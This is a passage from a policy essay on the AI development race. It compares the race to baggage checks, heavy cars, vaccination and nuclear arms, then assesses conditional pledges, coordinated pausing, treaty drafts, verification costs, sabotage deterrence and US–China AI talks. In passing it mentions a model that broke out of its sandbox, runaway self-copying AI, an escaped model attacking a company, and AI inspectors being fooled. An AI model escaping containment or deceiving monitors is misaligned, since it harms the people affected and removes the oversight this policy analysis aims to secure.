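Hockey is a good comparison for racing but a poor one for shared danger. A player who values his safety more than winning can put on a helmet and be safer even if nobody else wears one. An AI developer has no equivalent precaution that would protect it regardless of what other developers do.

### Heavy cars

A heavy car protects the people inside it but endangers everyone else on the road. White (2004), in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, estimated that for each fatal crash the occupants of large vehicles avoid, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involve other people. If a million drivers replaced their cars with light trucks, a category that includes sport utility vehicles (SUVs) and pickups, between 34 and 93 more people outside those trucks would die each year. An earlier version of the study put the ratio at about 2.5 to one, so the ratio depends a good deal on the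 method. It may be much higher for the heaviest vehicles. SSTI's *The scramble for larger vehicles is putting more Americans’ lives in danger* (2024) cites an estimate by The Economist that for every life the heaviest 1 percent of SUVs and trucks save, more than a dozen people in other vehicles die.

Heavy cars also encourage other drivers to buy heavy cars. The National Safety Council describes drivers who feel they need a bigger vehicle because so many others have one. A driver who buys a small car makes other people safer but will fare worse in a collision with a pickup. Seat belts don't have this effect, since one driver's belt doesn't give other drivers a reason to buy a stronger one.

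Nobody has solved this problem either. White argued that no existing traffic law makes drivers of heavy vehicles account for the harm they do to others. According to The New York Times' *The deadly rise of giant trucks and SUVs*, annual pedestrian deaths in the United States have risen by about 75 percent since around 2009, while most other wealthy countries have had no similar increase. Larger vehicles are one suspected cause. A rule could help, but millions of people have already bought heavy cars and feel safer in them, so many would presumably oppose it.

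A developer that builds powerful AI to protect itself from its rivals resembles the driver of a heavy car in that both seek their own safety by endangering others. But the car protects its driver, whereas a developer that lost control of a superintelligence would die with everyone else. The comparison works better for smaller disasters. If a model helps criminals shut down hospitals, the patients suffer and the company may carry on much as before.

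### Other people's baggage

In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. The bag containing it had entered the baggage system in Malta, and nobody inspected it as it passed through Frankfurt and then London. In *Interdependent Security*, the economists Kunreuther and Heal (2002) use the case to show how one airline's carelessness can reduce the value of another's precautions.

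In their example, two airlines exchange bags. An airline that doesn't check its own passengers' luggage has a 20 percent chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb. If its partner doesn't check, there is also a 10 percent chance that a bomb will arrive in a transferred bag, which the airline has no time to inspect. Checking costs 185. The probabilities are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple.

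If checks cost each airline 185, they are worth the money when the partner also checks, because they save the airline 200 on average. If the partner doesn't check, they save only 180, because one time in ten a bomb from the partner would have destroyed the plane anyway. Each airline should therefore check only if the other does, as in a stag hunt. They are better off if both check, since neither checking costs each of them 280 in expected losses. If the checks cost 220 instead, the airlines would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

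The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example of three AI developers, because a rival might have caused the catastrophe anyway. An airline's baggage checks are therefore a much closer comparison for AI than a passenger's refusal to fly.

The number of careless partners also matters more for some dangers than for others. A bomb can explode only once, so if nine of ten airlines are careless, the tenth airline's checks are still worth about 181. A computer virus can infect every machine on a network, so with the same probabilities and nine of ten computers unprotected, protecting the tenth is worth only about 77. That value falls towards zero as the network grows. A runaway AI that could copy itself would be more like the virus.

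Fires in apartment buildings lie between the two. The insurance agent for Heal's own building said that a serious fire usually destroys the floor where it starts, damages two floors above with smoke and flames, and two below with water. A household that installs a sprinkler is therefore still exposed to fires from a handful of neighbours, but not from the whole city.

Small incentives can be enough in the baggage example. A bomb costs 1,000, but a fine of slightly more than 5 for not checking would make each airline check even if its partner didn't. Kunreuther and Heal also suggest that the airlines' trade association could have required checks and let its members refuse bags from any airline that ignored the rule. In the end, governments had to require the checks. Cities deal with fire similarly, through building codes. After the fire of 1666, London required new houses to have brick or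 stone walls.

An AI developer can't refuse a rival's runaway system the way an airline can refuse a bag. An airline that checks luggage has to pay for staff and machines, but it doesn't lose the industry to a competitor that skips the checks. In the AI race, losing the lead can matter far more than the cost of safety work, so a fine for skipping that work would have to outweigh the loss of the lead.

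### Vaccination

Vaccination reverses the incentives in the baggage example. An airline has more reason to check bags when more of the other airlines do, but a person gains almost nothing from being vaccinated if everyone else already is and the disease spreads only between people.

Smallpox was an extreme case. Writing in 1973, Schelling noted that the United States had had no confirmed case since 1949, while complications from the vaccine killed six to eight Americans a year. He imagined the health service announcing that two-thirds of the population should be vaccinated, but that anyone would be better off in the unvaccinated third. He then asked what parents would choose for their own children.

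Vaccination involves free-riding but hardly any racing. An unvaccinated person doesn't gain an edge over the vaccinated, so nobody refuses a vaccine for fear of falling behind. The comparison therefore suits published safety research better than the decision to slow down. Governments dealt with free-riders by providing vaccines at no charge and requiring them for school, and the world eradicated smallpox by 1980. Unlike AI restraint, vaccination also protected each person who chose it, even in a country where most others refused.

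### A crowd on thin ice

In a 2023 essay for Time, Grace compared AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice with great riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully. But one person thinks that although sprinting might break the ice and drown them all, Bob might sprint anyway, and less carefully than they would.

Grace offered the comparison with sprinters on ice in place of the usual one with an arms race, where a country that gets far enough ahead can win. In AI, she wrote, "the winner may be advanced AI itself." The ice comparison reflects this danger because the sprinter drowns with the others. It also shows a gap in the sprinter's reasoning, since running more carefully than Bob helps only if it keeps Bob from running. If Bob runs too, the ice has to bear two sprinters instead of one.

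The corresponding question for AI is whether the first superintelligence would end the danger from later ones. If it would, a careful developer that finishes first has in effect stopped Bob, but otherwise the developer has added its own risk to his.

Grace's image also assumes that the riches are abundant, so slow walkers lose little by arriving late. If the first person across could keep everything, as some people expect with superintelligence, the crowd would have a much stronger reason to run. And people on the ice can see who is running, while AI developers do much of their work in secret.

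Countries have treated some real technologies more as the patient crowd would. Grace points out that they barely pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of people, although these might make them more competitive, and that as far as she knows they never explicitly agreed to hold back. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. This is encouraging evidence that competition doesn't force every country to use every technology. But any competitive advantage from edited babies would take decades to appear, so a country has time to wait and see what others do. A country that feared falling months behind in AI would feel much less free to wait.

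### Ukraine or a second militia?

In the November dispute about stopping alone, Alexander defended the careful developers with four comparisons, which Pace quotes in full:

- Alexander thinks both main American parties lie constantly but supports the Democrats as the lesser evil, and wouldn't want their candidates to drop out and let the Republicans win.
- War is evil, but nobody should ask Ukraine to surrender, its soldiers to desert or its arms suppliers to stop.
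- Every country should sign a treaty to scrap nuclear weapons, but none should scrap its own while its enemies keep theirs.
- Alexander hates Twitter and wishes nobody used it, but stays on it so that bad people don't dominate public debate.

Alexander admits that none of these is perfect. All four make withdrawal look foolish, because the party that withdraws hands control to someone worse and gets little or no safety in return. Ukraine itself is an example of the nuclear point. In 1994, it agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in exchange for security assurances from Russia, among others, and Russia invaded twenty years later. (Ukraine had never had the codes to launch them.)

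Pace replies with different comparisons. In one, Mexican drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens builds its own army to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. In another, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would kill everyone on earth. A country called Badistan is secretly arming so that it can use this threat to seize power, and Thirdistan races to make the same threat first. Pace also imagines a social media platform so addictive that its users forget to eat and die. Some worried people build a second, equally deadly platform, which they promise to fix once everyone has joined. Pace asks whether the government should reward the citizens' army if somebody stops the cartels, and whether other countries should reward Thirdistan if somebody stops Badistan.

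Alexander and Pace disagree about whether the careful party's own product is the danger. Ukraine's army might do terrible things, but a Ukrainian victory is not the disaster the army exists to prevent. If the citizens' army overthrows the government, however, the disaster has happened, even if the cartels are in prison.

Which set fits AI therefore depends on how dangerous a careful company's AI would be. If it carried a 5 percent risk of catastrophe and a careless company's carried 20 percent, the careful company could fairly be compared to Ukraine. If the figures were 70 and 72 percent, it would be far more like the second army. Mowshowitz respects people who think alignment is close to hopeless during a race, but he isn't fully convinced and thinks it could still be difficult but entirely doable. Neither set of comparisons can settle how dangerous a careful company's AI would be, because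 each presupposes an answer.

The two sets also differ in who has to decide. Pace's first two cases include a government or a powerful country that can stop both sides. Alexander would presumably agree with Pace about those, since his first choice is a pause that binds everyone. His own comparisons are about what to do when nobody has that power. Only Pace's last example addresses that question, by asking what an AI safety employee should do when their company decides to build a doomsday device because a competitor is building one and its own people are more upstanding. The employee can stay, or quit and condemn both companies. This example tests Alexander's view more fairly, but calling the product a doomsday device again assumes that the careful company's version is about as deadly as the other.

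Anyone can see that Russia invaded Ukraine, but outsiders have a much harder time judging which AI company is the careful one and mostly have to rely on what the companies say about themselves. Every developer in the race can therefore see itself as Ukraine, which fits Vitalik's complaint that anyone can claim to be the good guys.

### Bombs that go off when built

Supporters of an AI treaty most often compare it to nuclear arms control. Hunter Ash objected to this comparison, arguing that building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* answers by treating building nuclear weapons and using them as separate games.

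In the essay's example, an arsenal costs 1, and a country that gets one before its rival can take 2 from it. A country gains 1 if it builds alone, loses 2 if only its rival builds, and loses 1 if both build. Building is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. Using the weapons is different because the other side can retaliate. A country that strikes first loses 2, but it loses nothing if both sides hold fire. If the rival is going to strike, the country loses 4 by striking too and 5 by holding fire. These payoffs make using the weapons a stag hunt.

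The United States and the Soviet Union failed to prevent a nuclear arms race, but they never fired their tens of thousands of warheads at each other. If Ash is right, countries couldn't build superintelligences and then keep a tense peace by not using them. They would need to agree to stop building altogether before anyone had one. Nuclear treaties could tolerate a little cheating, since a few hidden warheads hardly mattered when each side had thousands. A single hidden AI project might be decisive, which makes verification both harder and more important.

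Ash's point also helps the case for an agreement, though. If building is as dangerous as firing, a country that builds in secret risks destroying itself. It has less to gain from cheating than a country that hides a few bombs in a warehouse, where they are unlikely to hurt it.

Building an AI model is separate from using it as long as the model can be contained. A developer can train today's models and keep them off the market, as OpenAI did with the model that later broke out of its sandbox. The separation ends only when a model is so capable that nobody can safely run it, even for testing. Until then, countries can still make agreements about how they use AI. But commercial AI is used every day, whereas a nuclear weapon deters without being launched, so a government that slows AI down also has to give up income and useful services.

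The essay mentions a closer nuclear parallel in a footnote. Before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the test alone might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, including people in the country that carried it out. They calculated the probability, found it small and went ahead. If it had been high, neither side in the war would have gained by testing first. The physicists could work out how nuclei behave at a given temperature, but nobody can do an equivalent calculation for a superintelligence.

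### The comparisons side by side

| Comparison | Who gets hurt | Does holding back alone lower the danger? | Does it put that party at a disadvantage? | What solved the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | Everyone | Partly, and it may backfire | Yes | Nothing yet |
| Hockey helmets | The bareheaded player | Yes, for that player | Slightly | A league rule |
| Heavy cars | Mostly people outside the car | Yes, for others | Yes, in a crash | Nothing yet |
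| Airline baggage | Passengers and airlines | Partly | Only the cost of checking | Government requirements |
| Apartment fires | The household and its neighbours | Partly | Only the cost of sprinklers | Building codes |
| Vaccination | Mostly the unvaccinated | Yes, for that person and others | Hardly | Free vaccines and school requirements |
| Thin ice | Everyone on the ice | Partly | Only if the riches run out | Imaginary case |
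| Voting for the lesser evil | The whole country | No | Yes | Nothing yet |
| Ukraine's defence | Mostly Ukrainians | No | Yes, decisively | Nothing yet |
| Nuclear arsenals | Potentially everyone | Slightly | Yes | Deterrence and treaties, in part |
| Staying on Twitter | Public debate | Hardly | Yes, in influence | Nothing yet |
| A second army, nuclear power or deadly platform | Everyone within reach | Yes, if someone stops the rival | Yes, if nobody does | Someone able to stop both |

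No comparison matches AI on all of the first three questions. Baggage checks best match how the risks combine, while hockey shows why people who want a rule might not follow it before it is adopted. A closer comparison would be a hockey rink where any player who fell without a helmet could bring the roof down on everyone.

Each everyday problem in the table that people solved also had an existing authority (the hockey league, the city or the national government) that could give orders to everyone involved. A government can give orders to the AI developers in its own country, but nobody has that authority over both the United States and China.

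### How many have to join?

Without such an authority, some developers or countries would have to restrain themselves while others did not. Schelling asked how many people have to join a group like that before its members do better than if nobody had held back, and called this number *k*. Safety research is more like a lighthouse, which shipowners can build once enough of them share the cost, however many other ships use the light for free. Slowing down is more like limiting a whale catch, which is harder because the number of whalers outside the group matters more. If enough others hunt without limit, the rest won't benefit from holding back, however much they reduce their own catch.

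Suppose five AI developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which makes the total risk 41 percent. Stopping is as bad for a developer as losing 15 percentage points of its own chance of survival, and nobody reacts when others stop. Total risk falls by 6.6 points if one developer stops and by 13.9 if two do, so neither is worthwhile. If three stop, it falls by 22 points, so *k* is three. Each of the three would still prefer to leave, because its own restraint accounts for only 8.1 of those points, so they need some way to enforce the agreement among themselves.

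The two developers left outside could then make a deal of their own. If both stopped, the remaining 19 percent risk would disappear, which is also worth more to each of them than the 15 points it would give up. But if the original group had four members, the last developer could remove only its own 10 percent by stopping, so it would carry on. Schelling noticed the oddity that a group can be too large to attract the people still outside it. He also saw that the group could get around this by threatening to break up. The last developer would rather give up 15 points than go back to a risk of 41 percent, so it should join if it believes the threat.

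Schelling assumed that everyone was alike, but AI developers aren't. Suppose one of the five is so reckless that its project has a 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the other four all stop, total risk falls only from about 93 percent to 90, and each of them gives up 15 points to gain 3. In that case, no group is worth joining unless it includes the reckless developer.

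## What would make joint restraint hold?

A developer that would stop if enough others did can sign a pledge that takes effect only after a certain number of developers have signed. Until then, the developer carries on as before. This kind of conditional commitment removes the fear of stopping alone, because a developer that signs loses nothing if the others refuse.

Whether a pledge to stop would hold depends partly on how many signatures it needs to take effect. In the earlier example, five developers each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and stopping was as bad for each as losing 15 percentage points of its own chance of survival. Suppose the pledge needs all five signatures and four developers have signed. If the fifth refuses, the total risk stays at 41 percent. If it signs, it gives up the equivalent of 15 points and the risk falls to zero, so it should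 sign. If the pledge needs only three signatures, three developers can lower the risk to 19 percent by signing, and the other two benefit without giving anything up. Each developer would prefer to be one of those two, so they may all wait for others to sign. Requiring all five signatures prevents this free-riding, but it lets one stubborn developer block the pledge.

Once all five developers have stopped, each is tempted to restart secretly. A developer that does so gets its 15 points back and creates a risk of only 10 percent, but if the others find out and restart too, the risk returns to 41 percent. With these numbers, a developer gains from cheating only if the chance of discovery is below about 16 percent. Quite weak monitoring can therefore be enough to sustain a pledge, as long as the others really would restart.

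### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett proposed a version of this for frontier developers in "Coordinated Pausing" (2023). The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work too.
4. The developers study the dangerous capability and prepare precautions.
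5. They resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Public pressure could hold developers to this, or they could sign an agreement, share a single auditor, or obey a law that requires it.

Under this scheme, a developer that reports a danger doesn't fall behind its rivals, because they stop too. It still loses time and money, so it has some reason to test less rigorously. That favours an outside auditor or a legal requirement over tests that each company designs for itself.

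Rivals who agree to hold back a product may also be breaking competition law. American and European authorities distrust agreements between competitors to limit what they make, sometimes with good reason. In 1969, the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls. AI developers could ask regulators for clearance in advance, or each could publish its own conditions for pausing without negotiating with the others. Publishing separately is legally safer, but it leaves each company unsure whether its rivals' conditions match its own.

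### One rule for a whole country

A law solves the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute are not forming a cartel. It also binds developers that would never have signed a pledge and, unlike the voluntary White House Accord, could limit the speed of AI development.

According to the AI policy publication Transformer, Congress had three major proposals before it in early December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would let the government block dangerous models, but only the SAFE AI Act would let it limit how fast capabilities grow.

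Approval before release does little about a race inside the companies, where developers can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training as well. Lifland agrees, but expects officials to face contested judgement calls, because nobody can yet reliably measure the risk from a model. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Officials would still have to decide what counts as research, but they could enforce much of the cap by counting chips instead of predicting what a model might do.

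A national law leaves foreign developers free to continue, so people who want a long pause have also drafted agreements between countries.

### A treaty that freezes the frontier

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. They expect that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by the United States and China that did nothing about other countries might gain a couple of years. Their agreement would therefore start with those two countries and use trade benefits, sanctions and eventually force to bring in or restrain the rest.

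The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs:

- Countries would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times that many.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list.
- Smaller runs would need no permission.
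- Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. They could still use it to run existing models.

The chip limit helps enforce the training limits, though small violations would still be easy. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years at full capacity to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only about a week to reach 10²².

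A limit on computing power alone would gradually stop working, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a third each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the limit would achieve what now takes about 240 times as much computation. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI systems more capable or help people evade monitoring. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to keep the limit effective.

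An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement, and either country could veto a decision of the technical staff. If somebody suspected a secret project, the council could order an inspection, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the council decides by consensus, so as written, either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. The draft relies on both countries' intelligence agencies to make up for this, but an agency that found something suspicious would still need a way to get inspectors into the site.

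### Who restrains the enforcers?

If sanctions and diplomacy failed, the draft would allow members to sabotage an illegal project or bomb its data centres. They could do this to a country that never signed, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and stop once the danger had passed.

A country under attack would have made no such promise, and it might have nuclear weapons. The draft calls force a last resort, but force works as a threat only if other countries believe someone would use it. A nuclear-armed outsider that doubted the threat could build what it liked. But if the threat is credible, a mistaken accusation could start a war.

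Critics also worry about what governments would do with their new domestic powers. Under the draft, governments would track researchers, interview them about their work and place AI chips under central control. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. They answer that without an agreement, one to ten people might control the first superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more.

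That reply is persuasive only if superintelligence is close and somebody could control it. If it is decades away, the surveillance will have achieved much less. The draft at least gives no single country control over the system, but the mutual veto protects the United States and China from each other better than it protects their citizens or smaller countries.

### Plan A

In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends, an agreement called Plan A delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040.

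Under Plan A, each side declares its computing power during the pause. Inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, and developers may train models only in clusters that have passed an audit. Unlike the treaty draft, which bans frontier research, Plan A has developers publish it, including model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Data centres that only serve customers can keep their work private.

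Publishing everything makes cheating easier to spot and lets safety researchers everywhere examine each new method. It also helps outsiders, who could copy the methods without accepting any limits. Plan A allows a good deal of copying because it is meant to bring several companies in several countries to similar capabilities, instead of letting one project gain an overwhelming lead.

If the deal collapsed, Plan A would also let each side destroy the computing power the other had added since signing, for example with kill switches in the chips. A country that broke the agreement would then have to race with roughly the chips it had at the start. The switches would have to be very secure, because otherwise a hacker or a nervous general could destroy much of a country's computing power.

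The draft treaty would stop AI development much sooner than Plan A, while the risks are easier to contain. It argues that once somebody has trained a model capable of catastrophic harm, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains models. Plan A keeps development going for six years after the agreement, which makes it easier to accept, but it depends on recognising the right moment to stop.

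### What inspectors can and cannot see

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could detect forbidden research. Large projects are fairly easy to spot because they need thousands of specialised chips, which only a handful of companies make, and data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Small experiments are harder to detect. Scher calls clusters of eight H100 chips "effectively undetectable", and about half of the new algorithms in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than such a cluster provides.

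Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret laboratory would eventually have to test its discoveries at scale, where inspectors are more likely to notice. That makes it hard to finish a frontier model in secret. But a country could still collect promising ideas during a pause and try them all as soon as the pause ends.

Governments can monitor researchers more easily than they can monitor ideas. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter for frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview many of them. Making the research illegal might also cut total research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, by Scher's admittedly speculative estimate. But AI systems are taking over more of this work, and they are easy to copy and hard to find, though governments can monitor them around the clock without violating anyone's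 privacy.

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance or discourage violations. Whistleblowers come first among the methods for finding secret projects. The American financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Resident inspectors could work inside AI companies, much as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. They could also test declared models for improvements that the declared training doesn't explain, which might reveal secret research even if no one finds the laboratory.

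Inspections can expose a country's secrets along with its violations. An inspector looking for forbidden training runs might see military software or a company's best methods. One proposed solution is to let an AI system read the code and report only violations, but then both countries have to trust that nobody has tampered with the AI or learned to fool it. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman (2020), who argue that arms control is rare because the openness it needs can threaten a country's security.

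Inspectors also need legal powers that governments will use. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the host cannot refuse. No member has ever demanded one, and an unused power may do little to deter cheating.

### Agreements have a clock

A joint pause also has to last. In Gan's model of a leader and a follower six months behind, a joint pause of 12 months lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent, barely below the 29 percent the leader achieves by pausing alone. An agreement helps mainly because neither country has to restart for fear of losing ground, so both can pause for longer. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 percent, and one of 36 months to 2.3 percent. These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes. If it doesn't, the 24-month pause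 leaves a risk of 79 percent.

But cheating becomes more attractive as the pause goes on. Both countries keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. The later the follower secretly resumes research, the faster it can reach the level where the leader stopped, even though the visible gap between them hasn't changed. The leader then has less time to discover the cheating and respond, so deterring it takes more monitoring.

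Gan gives each outcome a value. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country before monitoring costs, and an open race is worth 1. A country that secretly advances without an answer gets 3.2. If its rival discovers the cheating in time and restarts, the result is a race, so the cheater gets 1. Cheating stops paying once the chance of discovery in time reaches 32 percent:

3.2 − 0.32 × (3.2 − 1) ≈ 2.5

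If monitoring produces m findings a month on average, the chance of at least one within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Reaching 32 percent requires m × w to be about 0.383, so halving the available time doubles the monitoring needed. In the main example, Gan sets each country's monitoring cost at 27m:

| Month in which the follower starts to cheat | Months it needs to catch up | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
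|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

At month 24, both countries would rather race, which is worth 1, than cooperate with enough monitoring. Their preference changes at month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.89 months to catch up and monitoring uses up the entire gain from cooperating.

Several things move that date:

- If both countries do the same amount of safety research and each can verify the other's, cooperation holds until month 25.5. The pause becomes safer and therefore worth more, which makes cheating less tempting.
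- If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds until month 31.8. After that, a 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up, so this particular danger disappears.
- If the leader needs two months to restart after discovering a violation, the date moves forward to month 10.9. It moves to the same month if computing power doubles every three months instead of six.
- If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin.

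When rivals are more equal, the follower catches up sooner. If it had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Cooperation would then fail from the start at the normal monitoring cost, though it could begin if monitoring cost half as much. This complicates Plan A, which calls for several countries to reach similar capabilities and then pause for five years. Plan A's kill switches could help a great deal, because catching up gets faster as countries add chips during the pause. If a cheater knew it would lose those chips, it would need nearly as long to catch up in the fourth year as in the first.

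The pattern matters more than the exact months, because Gan chose the values of the outcomes as an illustration and says no evidence guides some of them. The model also treats being overtaken for a while as a decisive defeat, although in the main example the leader would still finish the takeoff period first after restarting. Even when monitoring is just good enough to make cheating not worthwhile, a country that cheats anyway has a 68 percent chance of getting away with it, so a government that overestimates its chances might try.

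The threat to restart also has to be believable. Fear of AI gives countries a reason to sign, but too much fear can make them unwilling to punish cheating. If a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, a leader that discovers cheating may be better off waiting than joining the race. When Gan uses the scenario's own risks instead of the milder ones above, the threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race more survivable. Cooperation then holds only until month 10.4.

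### Leaving the agreement

A country can break an agreement openly as well as in secret. The treaty draft would require a departing country to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other members could still attack its projects afterwards. Few governments would accept such limits on their freedom. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built a bomb despite heavy sanctions.

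*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends requiring only four months' notice of withdrawal, because that is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build. This would let members respond if a country outside the agreement suddenly began to catch up. Even with short notice, an open withdrawal is much less dangerous than a secret one, since everyone else can start preparing on the first day.

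The paper also considers how an agreement should end if it succeeds. It favours a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. This partly addresses the fear that a pause would never end, while leaving time to decide what "safe enough" means. A simple expiry date would be easier to verify, but companies that expected the limits to lapse could spend the whole pause preparing to advance rapidly afterwards.

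Some opponents argue that a pause would backfire because chips and ideas would pile up, and AI would then advance more suddenly than if nobody had stopped. If computing power doubled every six months, there would be 64 times as much at the end of a three-year pause. In Gan's model, that increase makes research about eight times faster at the same capability. The simulated risk still falls to 2.3 percent because safety knowledge grows during the pause. But the model adds no risk for the speed of an advance, so it probably understates the danger of a sudden jump. An agreement could reduce that danger by limiting chip production during the pause or by raising the training limit in small steps afterwards.

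### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) with the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They argue that countries could deter each other without a formal agreement. If one appeared to be close to using AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and ultimately with missiles. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. To make this deterrence more stable, countries could explain in advance what would provoke them and build data centres far from cities.

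Deterrence of this kind needs very little trust, because a country that expects sabotage gains less by racing, whatever it thinks of its rival's promises. Deterrence also allows AI development to continue up to a point, which might make it acceptable to governments that would reject a pause.

The main criticism is that nobody knows where that point is. Unlike a missile launch, an AI project's progress toward a dangerous level can be gradual and invisible from above. A rival that strikes too early may start a war over an ordinary commercial model, and one that strikes too late may find that the developer has already copied the dangerous system elsewhere. Governments that expect an attack also have a reason to hide or disperse their projects, which makes both mistakes more likely. Gan, citing Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), also notes that advances in technology may make deterrence temporary.

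The treaty draft includes a similar threat with a clearer trigger: any unauthorised run above 10²⁴ operations counts as a violation. Inspectors could also resolve some suspicions before any state attacked. The threat of sabotage is probably more useful for enforcing an agreement than as a substitute for one.

### How the ozone treaty changed what countries wanted

Countries may also join a treaty without being threatened. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett, who later ran the threshold experiments with Dannenberg, explained how the Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption of these chemicals had ratified it, so the first to sign did not have to act alone.

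The treaty then banned members from trading these chemicals with outsiders. Such a ban mainly inconveniences members when few countries belong, but once most have joined, outsiders lose their suppliers and customers. Poorer countries also received extra time and, from 1990, money to pay for substitutes. In Barrett's account, these terms meant that a country that would have preferred to free-ride now did better by joining, provided enough others had already joined. Eventually every country in the United Nations ratified the protocol.

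Suppose a middle-sized country would gain 20 from its own frontier AI programme and only 5 from the extra safety if it stopped, so it carries on. If members of an AI agreement sell chips only to each other, and access to chips for ordinary services is worth 30, the country does better by giving up the programme and joining. The treaty draft works much like this. It would let members use AI chips under supervision and deny outsiders both the chips and the machines that make them.

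The trade ban should work well on countries that depend on imported chips. It is much less likely to move the United States or China, which would have to organise it. The ozone treaty had an easier start in that respect. An American government study had found that phasing out the chemicals would gain the country more than $1 trillion, mostly by avoiding deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion, even if no other country did the same. For the United States, cutting these chemicals was therefore close to a personal precaution, and the treaty mainly had to bring in other countries.

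Violations of the ozone treaty were also unusually easy to detect because banned chemicals can be measured in the air, whereas a secret AI training run leaves no such trace. In 2018, scientists discovered from air measurements that someone was still making a banned chemical, and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again within about two years.

### US–China talks in late 2026

The Chinese and US governments have started to talk about AI, mostly through officials who handle trade. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they held their first dialogue in September, during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations. Later that month, Xi visited Washington and the two countries agreed to continue. Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that they would discuss both risks and benefits, meet again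 in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

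On November 11, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun.

The treaty draft includes a six-stage path to a full agreement. In the second stage, the two countries would set up a secure channel between AI officials, tell each other where their large data centres are, and give warning of major training runs. Limits on training come later. The September agreement set up a way to talk after an accident but did not include declarations of computing power, inspections or limits on development.

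An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an escaped American model attacked a Chinese company and Beijing suspected the US government of ordering it. It would also give officials practice at sharing bad news. Because the talks grew out of trade negotiations, the negotiators already bargain over tariffs and could in principle offer access to chips or markets in return for inspections.
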